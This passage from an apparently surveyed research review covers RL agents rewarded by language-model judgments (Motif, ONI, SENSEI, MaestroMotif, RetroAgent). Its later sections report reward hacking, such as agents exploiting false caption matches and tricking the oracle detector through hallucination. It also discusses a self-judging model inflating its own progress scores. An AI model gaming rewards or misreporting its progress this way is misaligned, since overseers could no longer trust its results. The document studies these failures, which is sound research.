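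People's ratings of interest and difficulty were not highly correlated, which supports OMNI's decision to treat interest and learnability as separate questions. There is less evidence on how well language models agree with people in games. The 2026 study of goal selection mentioned earlier found that language models and people choose differently when they set their own goals, but it didn't test OMNI's problem of choosing which tasks an agent should practise next.

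### Agents left without a task or a reward

OMNI uses a language model's judgments of what is interesting to direct a separate agent. By 2026, language models could control a simulated body well enough for researchers to drop the separate agent. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put 13 copies of an agent on a simulated island and left each for thirty hours without a task, score or reward. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and received the island's state as text. They could move, jump, and pick up, place or throw objects. Every hour, the island returned to its starting state and the agent lost its working context but kept its notes.

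The agents found many things to do, including stacking blocks into towers, climbing hills, setting up bowling pins, and testing how throws worked. One discovered that a block thrown in mid-jump went much higher than one thrown from the ground, and recorded the heights in a table. But the agents' activities also became less varied. The agent that recorded the throws spent most of the second half of its run laying out a different pattern on the ground every hour. Another spent most of its thirty hours on patterns and never climbed onto a raised platform. Some agents stopped acting for a while and replied with a single dot each time they were prompted to continue.

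These agents had no assigned task, but a file in their workspace described them as curious, easily bored, and keen to explore and learn. Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without this file and with a shorter prompt, to test how sensitive the behaviour was to the prompting. All the agents also received an automatic prompt to continue whenever they stopped.

Cloos and colleagues then gave the agents four measurable goals, such as building the tallest possible tower in a fixed time. The experienced agents generally did better than agents new to the island. Deleting their notes on a technique hurt performance on the goal that needed it, which shows that the knowledge was in their notes. An agent also did better after a false belief it had picked up was deleted from its notes.

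OMNI would predict this sort of benefit from practising varied and worthwhile activities. But the comparison was with agents that had no experience, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from choosing interesting activities and how much from spending thirty hours on the island.

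## Judging during play, from images and for separate skills

Motif needs a dataset of game messages before training starts, works only in games that print such messages, and learns one reward for everything the agent does. Three later systems each drop one of these restrictions. ONI annotates messages from the agent's own games during training, SENSEI compares images instead of messages, and MaestroMotif learns a separate reward for each skill.

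### Annotating the agent's own games

Motif used recordings of agents trained on the game score, even when the new agent's task gave almost no reward. In *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, Zheng, Henaff and colleagues object that this is circular, because an agent usually needs a reward it can learn from before it can produce varied recordings, and the intrinsic reward is added because such a reward is missing.

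Their system, ONI, starts without any recordings. It trains an agent with PPO on 480 copies of NetHack at once, while a second machine runs the annotator, a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters. Messages from the games go into a queue, and the annotator processes the newest first and sends its answers back to the training program. Neither machine waits for the other, so training slows only slightly, from about 32,000 game steps per second without an annotator to 30,000 with the simplest version of ONI. The speed falls to 26,000 if a reward network learns from the annotations at the same time.

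The annotator can't keep up with that. Over 2 billion steps, which take 19 to 20 hours, it labels about 810,000 messages, or roughly one for every 2,500 steps. This uses about 20 GPU-hours per run, compared with about 360 for Motif's full set of comparisons. But Motif's comparisons can be reused in any number of later runs, while ONI needs its annotator again for each one. On these figures, the two would use the same total GPU-hours after about 18 runs, though the models and hardware differ.

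Part of the saving comes from using a smaller annotator. When Zheng and colleagues reran Motif with Llama 3.1, the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions gave similar results on the score and oracle tasks, although size had made a clear difference with Llama 2.

ONI can turn the annotator's answers into reward in three ways:

- **Retrieval** uses a table of labels. The annotator labels each message as helpful or unhelpful, and the program looks up every message the agent receives. A helpful message earns 1, while an unhelpful or unlabelled one earns 0.
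- **Classification** trains a small network on the same labels. The network estimates the probability that the annotator would label a message helpful, and the agent earns 1 if this is above 0.5.
- **Ranking** is Motif's method, with pairs drawn from the agent's own games.

All three divide the reward by the cube of the episodic count, as Motif does. Retrieval and classification give the same reward for finding a few gold pieces as for finding hundreds, while ranking can give different rewards. Motif set its threshold at the median of a fixed dataset, but ONI's dataset keeps growing, so ranking needs a new way to set the threshold. ONI keeps a running mean and standard deviation, and rewards only messages at least 1.96 standard deviations above the mean. If the values followed a normal distribution, that would be the top 2.5%.

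ONI does not use players trained on the score, but its prompt still describes how to score. The prompt includes Motif's sentence in favour of killing monsters, collecting gold and going downstairs, along with four worked examples. One example labels "You hear someone counting money." as helpful because it means there is gold nearby.

### When a table of labels is enough

Zheng and colleagues tested ONI on the score task, the oracle task and the staircase tasks for levels 3 and 4, with five training runs each. Classification matched Motif on everything except the oracle task, where it still did well. Retrieval often did nearly as well, and ranking did not significantly improve on classification. Agents trained on the task reward alone failed on the three tasks with sparse rewards, which were the oracle task and both staircase tasks.

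Without any task reward, the methods led to different styles of play. Agents trained with ranking gained the most experience levels, while those trained with classification reached deeper levels, collected more gold and visited more places.

Retrieval does well because messages such as "You find a hidden passage" recur across early NetHack games, so one label can be reused many times. To test how many labels were needed, the researchers randomly discarded most of them before they reached the table. With only one in a hundred left, retrieval's performance on the oracle task dropped sharply, while classification did about as well as before because its network can generalize from labelled messages to similar new ones. Using a server with four GPUs instead of one roughly doubled the number of annotations but didn't significantly improve performance.

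A table of labelled captions is therefore enough when a few captions cover most of what happens and the annotator has time to label them. The table would be nearly useless if every caption contained something unique, such as the turn number, because the agent would never see a labelled caption again.

Ranking was sensitive to which messages the annotator compared. In one version, which drew pairs from a list of about 70,000 messages with duplicates removed, the agents failed to learn. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the annotator saw common messages too rarely. The empty message, for example, would appear in only about one pair in 35,000, although the agent receives it constantly and its value matters a great deal.

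Another of their comparisons raises the question of how much the annotator contributes at all. ELLM would need a query for every observation, so they built a substitute that needs no language-model judgments. It adds up standard word vectors for each message, does the same for a sentence describing the goal, and uses the cosine similarity between the two sums as the reward, again divided by the cube of the episodic count. Agents trained this way closely tracked or matched those trained with Motif and ONI, but they failed completely without the episodic count.

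So on these tasks, similarity to words like "killing monsters" and "collecting gold", combined with a rule against repetition, achieves most of what the annotator does. The annotator does better when the goal depends on how the words combine. Zheng and colleagues trained one agent to collect gold without killing monsters and another to kill monsters without collecting gold. The two goals use much the same words, and with word vectors the two agents played almost identically. With retrieval, one agent collected gold and the other fought, although the researchers had also relabelled the worked examples in the retrieval prompt to fit each goal.

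ONI could also have an advantage in parts of the game that no earlier player has reached, since its annotator always works on the agent's latest messages. The experiments don't test this, because all the tasks take place early in the game.

### Comparing images

Most environments don't describe themselves in words. Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025), in *SENSEI*, replace Motif's messages with images and its language model with GPT-4, a vision-language model, meaning one that accepts pictures as well as text. The method has four steps:

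1. An agent explores with a novelty bonus, and the program saves what it sees.
2. GPT-4 receives pairs of these images and picks the more interesting one.
3. A small network learns from these choices to give any single image a score, just as Motif's network learns to score a message.
4. A new agent explores, using the score as a reward. It also trains a world model, which learns to predict the score as well as what will happen next. The agent can then estimate how interesting a situation would be before reaching it.

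Motif's episodic count doesn't work here because two images are rarely identical. SENSEI replaces it with a second reward, based on uncertainty. Eight small networks each predict the next state of the world model, and the reward is the variance of their predictions. The predictions tend to vary less as the agent becomes familiar with a situation, so the reward for repeating something fades.

The total reward is

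exploration reward = α × interest + β × disagreement

and the weights depend on where the agent is. In one test, α is 1 and β is 0.1 until the predicted interest reaches the top tenth of its recent range. Above that, α drops to 0.3 and β rises to 1. At first the agent mainly heads for something interesting, such as a key. Once there, it mainly tries actions whose results it can't yet predict, such as picking the key up.

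Sancaktar and colleagues tested SENSEI in two small dungeons from MiniHack, a toolkit for building tasks out of NetHack. In one, the agent has to find a key and unlock a room with an exit. In the other, it has to take a key to a chest. They compared SENSEI with Plan2Explore, which uses only the disagreement reward. Over ten runs without task reward, SENSEI's agents picked up the key and opened the door and the chest more often than Plan2Explore's.

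Agents that used only the interest reward did worse, which shows why the second reward is necessary. In the chest dungeon, they often fetched the key and reached the chest, then stayed next to it. Standing at the chest with the key counts as interesting, and opening it ends the episode, so an agent that opens the chest gets no further interest reward.

Starting from the world model SENSEI had built in 500,000 steps, a new agent learned to solve the dungeons faster than agents that started from Plan2Explore's model or from nothing. Sancaktar and colleagues report that in the dungeon with the locked room, it needed roughly a hundredth as many steps as PPO, which took more than 20 million. That is about 200,000 steps, so the comparison seems to leave out the million steps spent collecting images and building the world model. Much of the advantage over PPO also comes from having a world model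 at all, so the comparison with an agent that has an untrained world model is fairer.

### A robot arm and a noisy annotator

The other test was Robodesk, a simulated robot arm at a desk with buttons, blocks, a ball, a drawer and a sliding cabinet. Over a million steps, SENSEI's agents handled most objects more often than agents using Plan2Explore or RND. The Plan2Explore agents mostly stretched the arm out, and the RND agents moved it around the middle of the desk, where it often hit the buttons. These results come from only three runs.

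The Robodesk prompt included hints that holding an object, pushing one or opening the drawer was interesting, and that a retracted arm was not. Sancaktar and colleagues therefore tried a version in which GPT-4 first looked at a picture of the desk and wrote its own description of what would be interesting to explore. Agents trained on its choices interacted with the objects about as often as before. This is good evidence that GPT-4 didn't need the hints, but both versions appear to have used image pairs that the researchers selected with a handwritten rule to contrast interesting and uninteresting behaviour.

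Judging from images can also cause errors. In Robodesk, the robot arm can hide an object, so GPT-4 judged each pair from two camera angles, and the program kept the pair only if the answers agreed. The answers agreed for 69.7% of 200,000 pairs. The researchers used a different version of GPT-4 for each angle, so some of the disagreement may come from the models. The agents interacted with objects more when a handwritten rule replaced GPT-4 as the judge, which suggests that GPT-4's mistakes held them back.

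In MiniHack, GPT-4 sometimes mistook the staircase at the entrance for the exit, much as Motif's annotator had misread a staircase leading up. The researchers replaced entrance staircases with plain floor. GPT-4 also refused some images, perhaps because the character's horned helmet looked demonic, so they drew every character as a tourist in a Hawaiian shirt. They also supplied the player's inventory as text, because the image didn't show it.

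SENSEI does not need captions, but it still needs a dataset collected beforehand. The first agent, which collects it, can explore without a task reward, an improvement on Motif's score-trained players. The later agent can be rewarded only for the kinds of behaviour that appear in that dataset. When the first agent had mostly pushed the cabinet and one of the blocks, the later agent concentrated on them too. With a richer dataset, collected by an explorer that knew the objects' exact positions, the later agent also used the ball, the drawer and the other block. Sancaktar and colleagues suggest annotating a second round of images from SENSEI's own exploration, which would bring it closer to ONI.

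Annotating 200,000 pairs from two angles costs about $1,200, at $0.002 to $0.004 per answer. Annotation can run in parallel and took about 40 minutes for one angle. Training is much slower, at about 7.5 steps per second, so a million steps takes around 37 hours. ONI covers the same number of steps in under a minute because NetHack is fast to simulate and ONI's agent has no world model to train.

### One reward per skill

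A single reward for good play can't ask the agent to go down the stairs now and back up later. *MaestroMotif* keeps Motif's method but applies it several times, with a different preference each time. The MaestroMotif researchers described five skills for NetHack:

- The Discoverer explores the current level, fights and picks things up.
- The Descender looks for stairs down and takes them.
- The Ascender does the same for stairs up.
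- The Merchant deals with shopkeepers.
- The Worshipper uses altars, which reveal whether an item is cursed.

For each skill, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters compares pairs of game situations according to the skill's description, and a separate reward network learns from its choices. For example, the language model picks going down for the Descender skill and going up for the Ascender skill.

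Messages alone weren't enough for such specific preferences, so the annotator also receives the dungeon level, the experience level and how the player's situation has changed over the last 100 steps. For example, a player who is "hungry" may previously have been full or fainting, and only the change from fainting is an improvement. Without these statistics, performance fell to about 30% of its full level.

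MaestroMotif also changes Motif's reward formula. It counts repetitions over the last 20 steps rather than the whole game, so an event earns the full reward again once it has been absent that long. This suits skills that the agent uses repeatedly. The threshold is also higher, so only the top 15% of values earn any reward, or the top 5% for the Discoverer.

A larger language model, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, writes the code that connects the skills. One function determines when each skill may start, another determines when it should stop, and a third piece of code chooses the next skill. During training, this code sends the agent down through the first few levels and back up, exploring each level on the way. It calls the Merchant when a shopkeeper is nearby and the Worshipper when an altar is nearby.

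Practising all the skills within the same game matters a lot, because most skills failed to improve when each episode used only one. An agent that only uses the Merchant skill must first find a shop, but it isn't rewarded for exploring. In a shared game, the Discoverer and Descender skills get the agent to the shop. The simple skills improve first, and the rarer ones follow once the agent reaches the places where it can use them.

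After training, a user describes a new task in words, and the larger model writes new code to select the skills. It tests the code in a simple simulation it also wrote, and revises it up to three times. The skills need no further training. Each program takes about 9,000 tokens (pieces of text) and costs a few cents.

### What MaestroMotif could do in NetHack

The tasks involve reaching particular places or using shops and altars. The Gnomish Mines are a side branch of the dungeon, Minetown is deeper inside them, and Delphi is the Oracle's level. The table compares MaestroMotif with Motif agents trained separately for each task, agents trained on the task reward plus the game score, and a Llama model that plays directly. The first three rows are success rates, and the last three are average counts.

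| Task | MaestroMotif | Motif | Task reward and score | Llama as player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the Gnomish Mines | 46% | 9% | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| Reach Delphi | 29% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Reach Minetown | 7.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Shop transactions | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Items priced in a shop | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Items checked at an altar | 1.60 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

Motif's success rate of 2% on the Delphi task is far below its rate of about 30% on the older oracle task. The set-ups differ, but the agent achieved most of those earlier successes in an unintended way, and the new task requires it to reach the level itself.

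Three longer tasks combined several goals. In the easiest, the agent had to alternate between the first three levels until it had 20 gold pieces and 25 kills, then quit the game. MaestroMotif succeeded 24.8% of the time. In the second, it had to reach experience level 4 before leaving the first dungeon level, then sell an item and survive another 300 steps. It succeeded 7.1% of the time. In the third, it had to find the Gnomish Mines, eat there after getting hungry, and then reach Delphi. It succeeded 7.9% of the time. Motif and the language model that played directly never succeeded at any of the three.

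These tasks suit code particularly well because a program can use a single variable to record that the agent has eaten, while a Motif agent would have to learn the whole sequence from one reward.

MaestroMotif also benefited from the researchers choosing both the skills and the tests, since the Merchant and Worshipper skills closely match the shop and altar tasks. The prompt for the last task also contained much of the plan, including where the Mines branch off, a recommendation to use the Discoverer to find food there, and an instruction to head straight for the Oracle afterwards. So MaestroMotif may need a person who knows the game well, even though it needs no training for a new task.

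To check whether this knowledge explained the results, the MaestroMotif researchers gave the same information to Motif and to the language model that played directly. Neither improved noticeably, so the knowledge is of little use without separate skills to apply it. This test doesn't show how MaestroMotif would do on a task that none of its five skills fits. The researchers acknowledge that MaestroMotif can do only what its skills can be combined to do.

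MaestroMotif also depends more on earlier recordings than Motif did. Its dataset contains games played by a Motif agent and by people, and leaving out the human games lowered performance. Agents trained on the game score rarely visit shops or altars, so their recordings would give the annotator little to judge.

### When the player judges itself

In all these systems, the player is a network separate from the judge. In *RetroAgent*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead train a language model to act, with its own assessment of its progress as part of the reward. They tested Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on text-based household tasks (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and two puzzle games, Sokoban and Minesweeper.

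After each episode, the model reviews what happened and produces a score φ between 0 and 1 for how much of the task it completed, a verdict of success or failure, and a written lesson. For instance, if a shopping agent finds the right item but doesn't buy it, the verdict is failure, but φ may still be fairly high.

The program compares φ with a baseline Φ. The agent makes several attempts at each task in every round of training, and Φ is the highest share of successful attempts in any earlier round. The intrinsic reward is

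intrinsic reward = max(φ − Φ, 0)

Suppose the agent's best round so far had two successes in eight attempts, so Φ is 0.25. A failed attempt with a φ of 0.6 earns a reward of 0.35. If a later round has six successes in eight, Φ rises to 0.75, and the same attempt earns nothing. The program adds this reward to the task reward and assigns the sum to every step of the episode.

Like Motif's episodic count, the baseline limits repeated rewards. But φ measures partial progress, while Φ measures complete successes. On a task the agent has never completed, Φ stays at 0, so the agent can earn the full value of φ for the same partial progress in every round. The baseline therefore protects least on the hardest tasks, where the agent relies most on its own judgment.

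Zhang and colleagues also prove that among policies with equal task reward, the combined reward favours those that more often produce "valuable" attempts. They define an attempt as valuable if φ exceeds the baseline by some margin, so the proof shows that the agent will seek high scores from itself, but not that those scores are correct.

They do give the judge some contact with the facts. In one version, the program tells the model whether the attempt really succeeded and shows it an earlier attempt with the opposite outcome, to help it see what made the difference. In the other version, training also improves the model's reviews:

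review reward = task reward if the verdict is correct, and 0 otherwise

This checks the verdict, but nothing directly checks φ, the number used to compute the intrinsic reward. A model that learns to recognise success may also get better at estimating progress, but it could give correct verdicts and still overestimate the progress made in its failed attempts. And if failed attempts have a task reward of 0, the model gets no reward for correctly recognising a failure.

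The lessons go into a memory. For a new attempt, the program can retrieve one that is relevant and has helped before, though it sometimes tries one it has rarely used. According to Zhang and colleagues, RetroAgent did better in all four settings than GRPO, a standard training method that compares several attempts at the same task. The gains were 27.1% in Sokoban, 18.3% in the household tasks, 15.4% in online shopping and 8.9% in Minesweeper. These gains come from the lessons and the intrinsic reward together, so they don't measure the value of self-judgment alone.

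Like Motif, RetroAgent uses a language model to judge text about what happened, and adds a reward based on that judgment to the task reward. RetroAgent's judge has the advantage of reading the whole attempt, whereas Motif's reward network scores one message at a time. RetroAgent also needs only one review per attempt.

But Motif's annotator is a different model from the player and finishes before training starts. Its mistakes don't change during training, and the player affects the reward only through the events it causes in the game. In RetroAgent, the same weights act and judge, so one misjudgment can both cause an error and hide it. If the model wrongly judges that it has put the right object in the right place, it may stop there and also give itself a high φ. The record it reviews includes its own actions, written as text, so training could also favour attempts that merely read well.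 In the version that trains the reviews, every update can change the judge along with the player.

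## How agents collect these rewards without playing well

An agent that learns from a language model's judgments can earn reward for events that don't help it play. The annotator may prefer the wrong event, the caption may be wrong, or the program may match the caption to the wrong goal. The annotator may also prefer something that helps most players but that this agent can't use. These errors can occur without a task reward, so they also affect agents that learn from the intrinsic reward alone.

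A wrong reward doesn't always lead to bad play. Rewards for useless events may be so scattered that they only add noise and slow the agent's learning. But if the agent can earn such a reward easily and reliably, training makes it more likely to do so, and it may end up earning reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose, which researchers call reward hacking. They can tell whether this has happened only by looking at what the agent does after training, not from a list of badly ranked messages.

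### Errors of judgment

Motif's reward network gave "It's a wall" one of its highest scores, although the message reports no progress. An agent could in principle collect this reward by walking into walls. Klissarov and colleagues don't report that any agent did, and the episodic count gives agents little reason to, since repeating one message forever earns at most about 1.2 times its first reward. Motif's agents also killed more monsters and lived longer than agents trained on the game score, so they can't have spent much of their time on walls, and the message's high score was probably just noise.

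The annotator's preference for longer messages could do more harm, because it affects many messages. The count treats each new wording as a new event, so an agent could keep earning a little extra by seeking out situations that produce long messages. For example, NetHack prints a longer message on a square that holds both a staircase and a helmet. The preference seems weak, though. The longest message in the published lists of best and worst messages, which begins "This time I shall let thee off with a spanking", is among the worst. Klissarov and colleagues did not report whether agents saw longer messages as training went on, so exploitation is possible but unproven.

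The message "Really attack the little dog?" rose in rank under the combat prompt. The game displays this question before the attack, and the agent earns the reward when it appears, even if the agent then answers no. Two questions about eating a corpse rank near the top under the default prompt, and the agent can likewise earn those rewards without eating anything.

The combat prompt also raised the reward for "The giant rat bites!" and "The jackal bites!", messages an agent can trigger by standing still next to a monster. Agents trained with this prompt evidently did more than stand still, because they killed 150% more monsters than agents trained without the hint. Whether they also attacked their pets more often is unknown, since Klissarov and colleagues did not report pet deaths for this prompt.

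Motif also has no penalties to discourage such behaviour, because its threshold sets low values to zero. Klissarov and colleagues acknowledge that this discards some meaning along with the noise. Removing the threshold would not fully restore the penalties, because the count would shrink them too. If the agent kicked its kitten ten times and got the same message each time, the tenth penalty would be a thousandth of the first. And if low-rated messages were penalised throughout the game, an agent might get more reward by dying early.

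A stronger annotator would probably misread fewer messages, but the evidence that this improves play is mixed. Larger Llama 2 annotators helped, but *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* found no clear difference between larger and smaller Llama 3.1 annotators, perhaps because the smaller model already judges common early-game messages well enough.

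Some errors would remain however good the annotator is. No model can tell from "The door opens." alone whether the door leads anywhere, and a model that follows instructions more closely might be just as likely to treat an instruction to fight as covering the pet. Errors can also persist because labels are stored. Once ONI's annotator has labelled a caption as helpful or unhelpful, the program doesn't query it about that caption again. This leaves more queries for new captions, but a mistake about a common caption can last for the whole run.

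### Errors in captions and matching

In ELLM's Crafter runs, goals that made no sense were 16.4% of the annotator's suggestions but 32.4% of the goals that earned reward. The share of goals that didn't fit the situation fell from 13.6% of suggestions to 1.1% of rewarded goals. The same pattern appeared with the alternative prompt, which had fewer example goals.

| Kind of goal | Original prompt: suggested | Original prompt: rewarded | Alternative prompt: suggested | Alternative prompt: rewarded |
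|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 64.9% | 66.5% | 34.1% | 44.4% |
| Makes no sense | 16.4% | 32.4% | 20.5% | 54.8% |
| Doesn't fit the situation | 13.6% | 1.1% | 21.0% | 0.8% |
| Not allowed by the game | 5.0% | 0% | 24.5% | 0% |

Du and colleagues explain both shifts by what the agent can do. It can't drink water where there is none, so most suggestions that don't fit the situation never earn a reward. Senseless goals can still earn one, because the program takes the caption from the action itself and counts a goal as achieved if the agent attempts the action in front of the right object. An agent that faces grass and attempts to mine it therefore earns the reward for "mine grass", whether or not anything happens. The same rule accounts for the remaining 1.1%, because an agent can sometimes earn the reward for mining stone without owning a pickaxe.

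The share of senseless goals rises only partly because unreachable ones drop out. If only the good and senseless suggestions remained, in their original proportions, the senseless share would rise from 16.4% to about 20%. It rose to 32.4%, so a senseless suggestion led to reward about twice as often as a good one. The ratio is nearly the same for the alternative prompt. A likely reason is that many senseless goals are easy. Mining grass takes one action and no tools, whereas the agent has to chase a cow before attacking it.

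The agent was therefore collecting a good deal of reward for senseless goals, but it still played the game and unlocked about 6 of the 22 achievements. The senseless goals took some of its time, but each goal earns reward only once per episode, so after mining grass the agent had to achieve something else to earn more.

ELLM's learned captioner caused another kind of reward error. Du and colleagues trained it to describe each step in full sentences, then used recordings of a skilled agent to measure how often its captions led to the right reward. It missed 11% of achievements on average. Chopping grass never earned its matching reward because people had described the result ("collect sapling") instead of the action. False rewards were more common than missed ones, especially between goals that share words such as "wood", "stone" or "collect". For example, an agent that chopped a tree would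 very probably earn the rewards for both "chop tree" and "chop grass" if both goals were on the list.

Performance nevertheless held up fairly well, probably because the program used the captioner during training only for steps on which the agent's action had succeeded. The agent was often rewarded for the wrong achievement, such as chopping grass when it had chopped a tree, but it could seldom earn a reward without doing something that worked.

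Matching errors can be much worse when a program compares text with pictures. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) used CLIP and X-CLIP, which turn text and either pictures or video into embeddings that a program can compare. A human expert gave their agents a list of instructions, and the program rewarded an agent when the embedding of its recent behaviour was close to that of the current instruction. One version, ELLM−, is modelled on ELLM but has no language model to suggest goals, so its errors can't come from an annotator's judgment.

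Huang and colleagues first tested the matching by itself. They took matching pairs of behaviour and instruction and changed them so that the behaviour no longer fulfilled the instruction, for instance by playing the behaviour backwards, adding "do not" to the instruction, swapping the order of two steps, or cutting one step out. The similarity stayed high, which they attribute to cosine similarity responding mostly to shared words and objects. "Take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" are scored as similar, and an instruction to pick up a tool and then fix a machine may match when the agent has only picked up the tool.

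Agents exploited these errors in *Montezuma's Revenge*. They were supposed to take the key and leave the room, but could earn reward in large parts of the room, even for falling off a cliff. Huang and colleagues observed that agents tended to favor the easiest rewarded actions, such as moving in one direction, and neglected the well-timed moves that the game requires. This is reward hacking, because the false rewards drew agents away from the task.

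A stronger annotator would not fix such errors as long as a separate, smaller model matches captions to goals. A language model could instead read the caption and decide whether the agent has met the goal. In ONI, a language model's labels distinguished two opposite goals that word vectors confused, which is some evidence that this would work. This approach requires a query for each new caption, and it doesn't help if the caption is false.

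### Rewards for things the agent can't use

Motif's annotator was right to prefer messages about armour and weapons, but the agent in the score task couldn't use these items. Without the episodic count, it got stuck in endless loops involving them.

An agent can earn more reward by repeating one event than by making progress. Suppose a message about a dagger is worth 1 and appears whenever the agent steps onto the dagger's square. By stepping off and on again, the agent earns 1 every second step, even though it gains nothing from seeing the dagger again. With γ at 0.99, the whole series is worth 1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + …, or about 50, while killing a monster with a reward of 1 adds only 1. Motif's count cuts the value of the series to about 1.2, which makes looking for a new message the better choice.

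Klissarov and colleagues attribute the loops to the missing actions, since the agent was pursuing items it could never obtain. That explains why it stuck to armour and weapons, but loops also occur when agents have all the actions they need. ELLM's agents kept repeating a few easy goals when each goal could earn reward more than once. When SENSEI's agents had only the interest reward, they often stood beside a chest that they could have opened. The common cause is that agents could earn reward repeatedly for the same situation.

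A rule against repetition makes the agent's limits matter much less. Motif's agent still earns a reward for finding armour it can't wear, but only about as much as for any other good message.

In ELLM, the agent's limits can be useful because it earns nothing for a bad suggestion it can't carry out. Motif's agent earns reward when a message appears, so it is rewarded for a message about a dagger before it would need to do anything with the dagger. Early reward makes learning easier when the agent can take the next step, but encourages pointless behaviour when there is no next step.

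To avoid this kind of error, the annotator would need information about which actions the agent has. More knowledge of NetHack wouldn't help and might make the error worse, because there are good reasons to prefer armour in the game. ELLM's prompt in Crafter lists the verbs the agent can use, but Motif's prompt has no such list. Adding one would be easy, though Klissarov and colleagues did not test it.

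### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is a reward for something the agent hasn't achieved, and a false negative is a missing reward for something it has. Huang and colleagues argue that false positives do more damage. They treat the extra reward as an estimate h(s) of how good a state is, and compare it with V*(s), the highest expected total reward from that state onwards under any policy. If the only task reward is 1 at the goal, V*(s) is γ raised to the number of steps still to go. If the agent is 60 steps away but a false match makes it look 20 steps away, the estimate is 0.82 and the true value is 0.55 when γ is 0.99.

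Their proof builds on work from 2021 by Cheng and colleagues, who set an upper limit on how much an agent can lose by learning from imperfect estimates. Apart from discounting and constant factors, the limit is the sum of two quantities:

- V*(s) − h(s), added up over the states that the best policy visits;
- h(s) − Ṽ*(s), added up over the states that the agent itself visits, where Ṽ* is the equivalent of V* once the extra reward is included.

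A false negative makes h too low. This increases the loss only at states on the best policy's path, and by no more than having no extra reward would. A false positive makes h too high at a state the agent may visit, and the agent learns to visit states with high reward. It makes sense that false positives would do more harm, but the proof only limits the possible damage and doesn't show that every false positive is worse than every false negative.

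Huang and colleagues also added errors to a perfect reward model. One version left out a share of the rewards for subgoals. Another gave all of these rewards but added a one-time reward of 0.1 at places covering the same share of the map. Performance fell further with the added rewards than with the missing ones, but the same percentage can mean very different amounts of error. On a map with 1,000 places and ten subgoals worth 1 each, a share of 10% would remove one reward of 1 or add a hundred rewards of 0.1, totaling 10.

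Full training runs compare the learned reward models with other methods, including DEIR, a novelty bonus, and PPO without any extra reward. The Minigrid task, set in a small grid world, requires the agent to carry out a long sequence of instructions. All scores use Hafner's formula, and higher is better.

| Extra reward | *Montezuma's Revenge* | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (PPO) | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
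| DEIR | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| ELLM− | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| ELLM− and DEIR | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 |
| ELLM− with BiMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.4 |
| ELLM− with BiMI, and DEIR | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

In Crafter and Minigrid, the agent did worse with ELLM− than with no extra reward, and ELLM− also removed much of DEIR's benefit. A second reward model, which looked only at the current frame, led to even lower scores in all three games. False positives don't explain all of this, because the models also missed many real successes in Minigrid. Huang and colleagues suspect that Minigrid's abstract shapes were too unlike the pictures the models had learned from.

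The researchers propose BiMI as a remedy. The agent earns a reward for each instruction only once, and only if the similarity exceeds a high threshold, which they set using examples of correct behaviour. The reward is 1 minus the share of steps on which that instruction matched in the previous round of training. If "climb the ladder" matched on 30% of steps, a new match would earn only 0.7, since an instruction that matches so often is probably matching by mistake. Motif's threshold and episodic count have similar purposes, but the count restarts every game, while BiMI's deduction carries over from one round of training to the next.

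BiMI helped a great deal in Minigrid. In *Montezuma's Revenge* it did little by itself but worked well with DEIR, perhaps because DEIR's novelty bonus gave the agent something to learn from between BiMI's rarer rewards. In Crafter it lowered ELLM−'s score, and even the best combination scored 13.1, below PPO without any extra reward. Either false positives aren't the whole problem in Crafter, or BiMI removed too many correct rewards along with the false ones.

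These results seem to contradict Du and colleagues, whose ELLM agents did well in Crafter despite a captioner with many false positives. Huang and colleagues point out that ELLM had help from the game's internal data and a modified set of actions. ELLM's agent also had to complete some action successfully to earn a false reward, and could earn each goal's reward only once per episode, whereas in *Montezuma's Revenge* an agent could earn one by falling off a cliff. False positives do the most damage when they are easier to earn than correct rewards and the agent can earn them repeatedly.

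Huang and colleagues chose long tasks with very sparse rewards, which they concede may exaggerate the harm from false positives. They add that rewarding partly correct behaviour could sometimes help an agent explore. False negatives can also be more harmful than their tests suggest. Leaving out a random subgoal may do little harm if other rewards guide the agent in the same direction. But ELLM's annotator never suggested the wooden pickaxe, a more serious omission because many of Crafter's later achievements depend on that tool.

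## When a language-model reward and a task reward are added together

In NetHack's oracle task, the mistake was in the task reward rather than in the intrinsic reward, as it was in the failures described so far. In the experiments with Motif, agents exploited this mistake only when they also received the preference reward.

### Success without leaving the first level

The agent has to stand next to the Oracle, who is on level 5 or deeper. According to NetHackWiki's *Oracle (monster)*, she never moves and harms only players who attack her, so the hard part is reaching her alive. Klissarov and colleagues knew of no agent that had made meaningful progress on this task without learning from expert players. Agents trained on the sum of the preference reward and the task reward succeeded about 30% of the time.

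When the researchers looked at how these agents succeeded, they found that the agents almost never went past the first level. They had learned the following routine:

1. The agent stays alive on the first level for thousands of turns, until it meets a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen.
2. It kills the mold and immediately eats the corpse.
3. It starts to hallucinate. In this state, NetHack displays each monster as some other, randomly chosen one, so a weak monster may look like a yeti.
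4. It finds another monster and stands next to it without attacking, although it would normally fight.
5. Eventually the monster appears as the Oracle, and the success detector declares the task complete.

The detector checks only whether the Oracle's symbol is next to the agent on the displayed map, not which level the agent is on or whether it is hallucinating. NetHack draws the Oracle as @, like other humans, but the detector looks for her specifically, so standing next to a shopkeeper doesn't count.

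The hallucination is a rule of the game and is unrelated to the language-model errors of the same name. The agents found the trick by trial and error, and it did not come from Llama 2.

The preference reward probably led the agents through part of the routine. Messages about killing monsters rank near the top, as do the game's questions about whether to eat a corpse, so the reward encourages an agent to kill a yellow mold and try to eat it. The end of the routine reduces the preference reward an agent can collect, because the agent has to stop fighting and completing the task ends the game. But the researchers weighted the task reward so heavily that one success was worth thousands of good messages.

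### Could the trick work so often?

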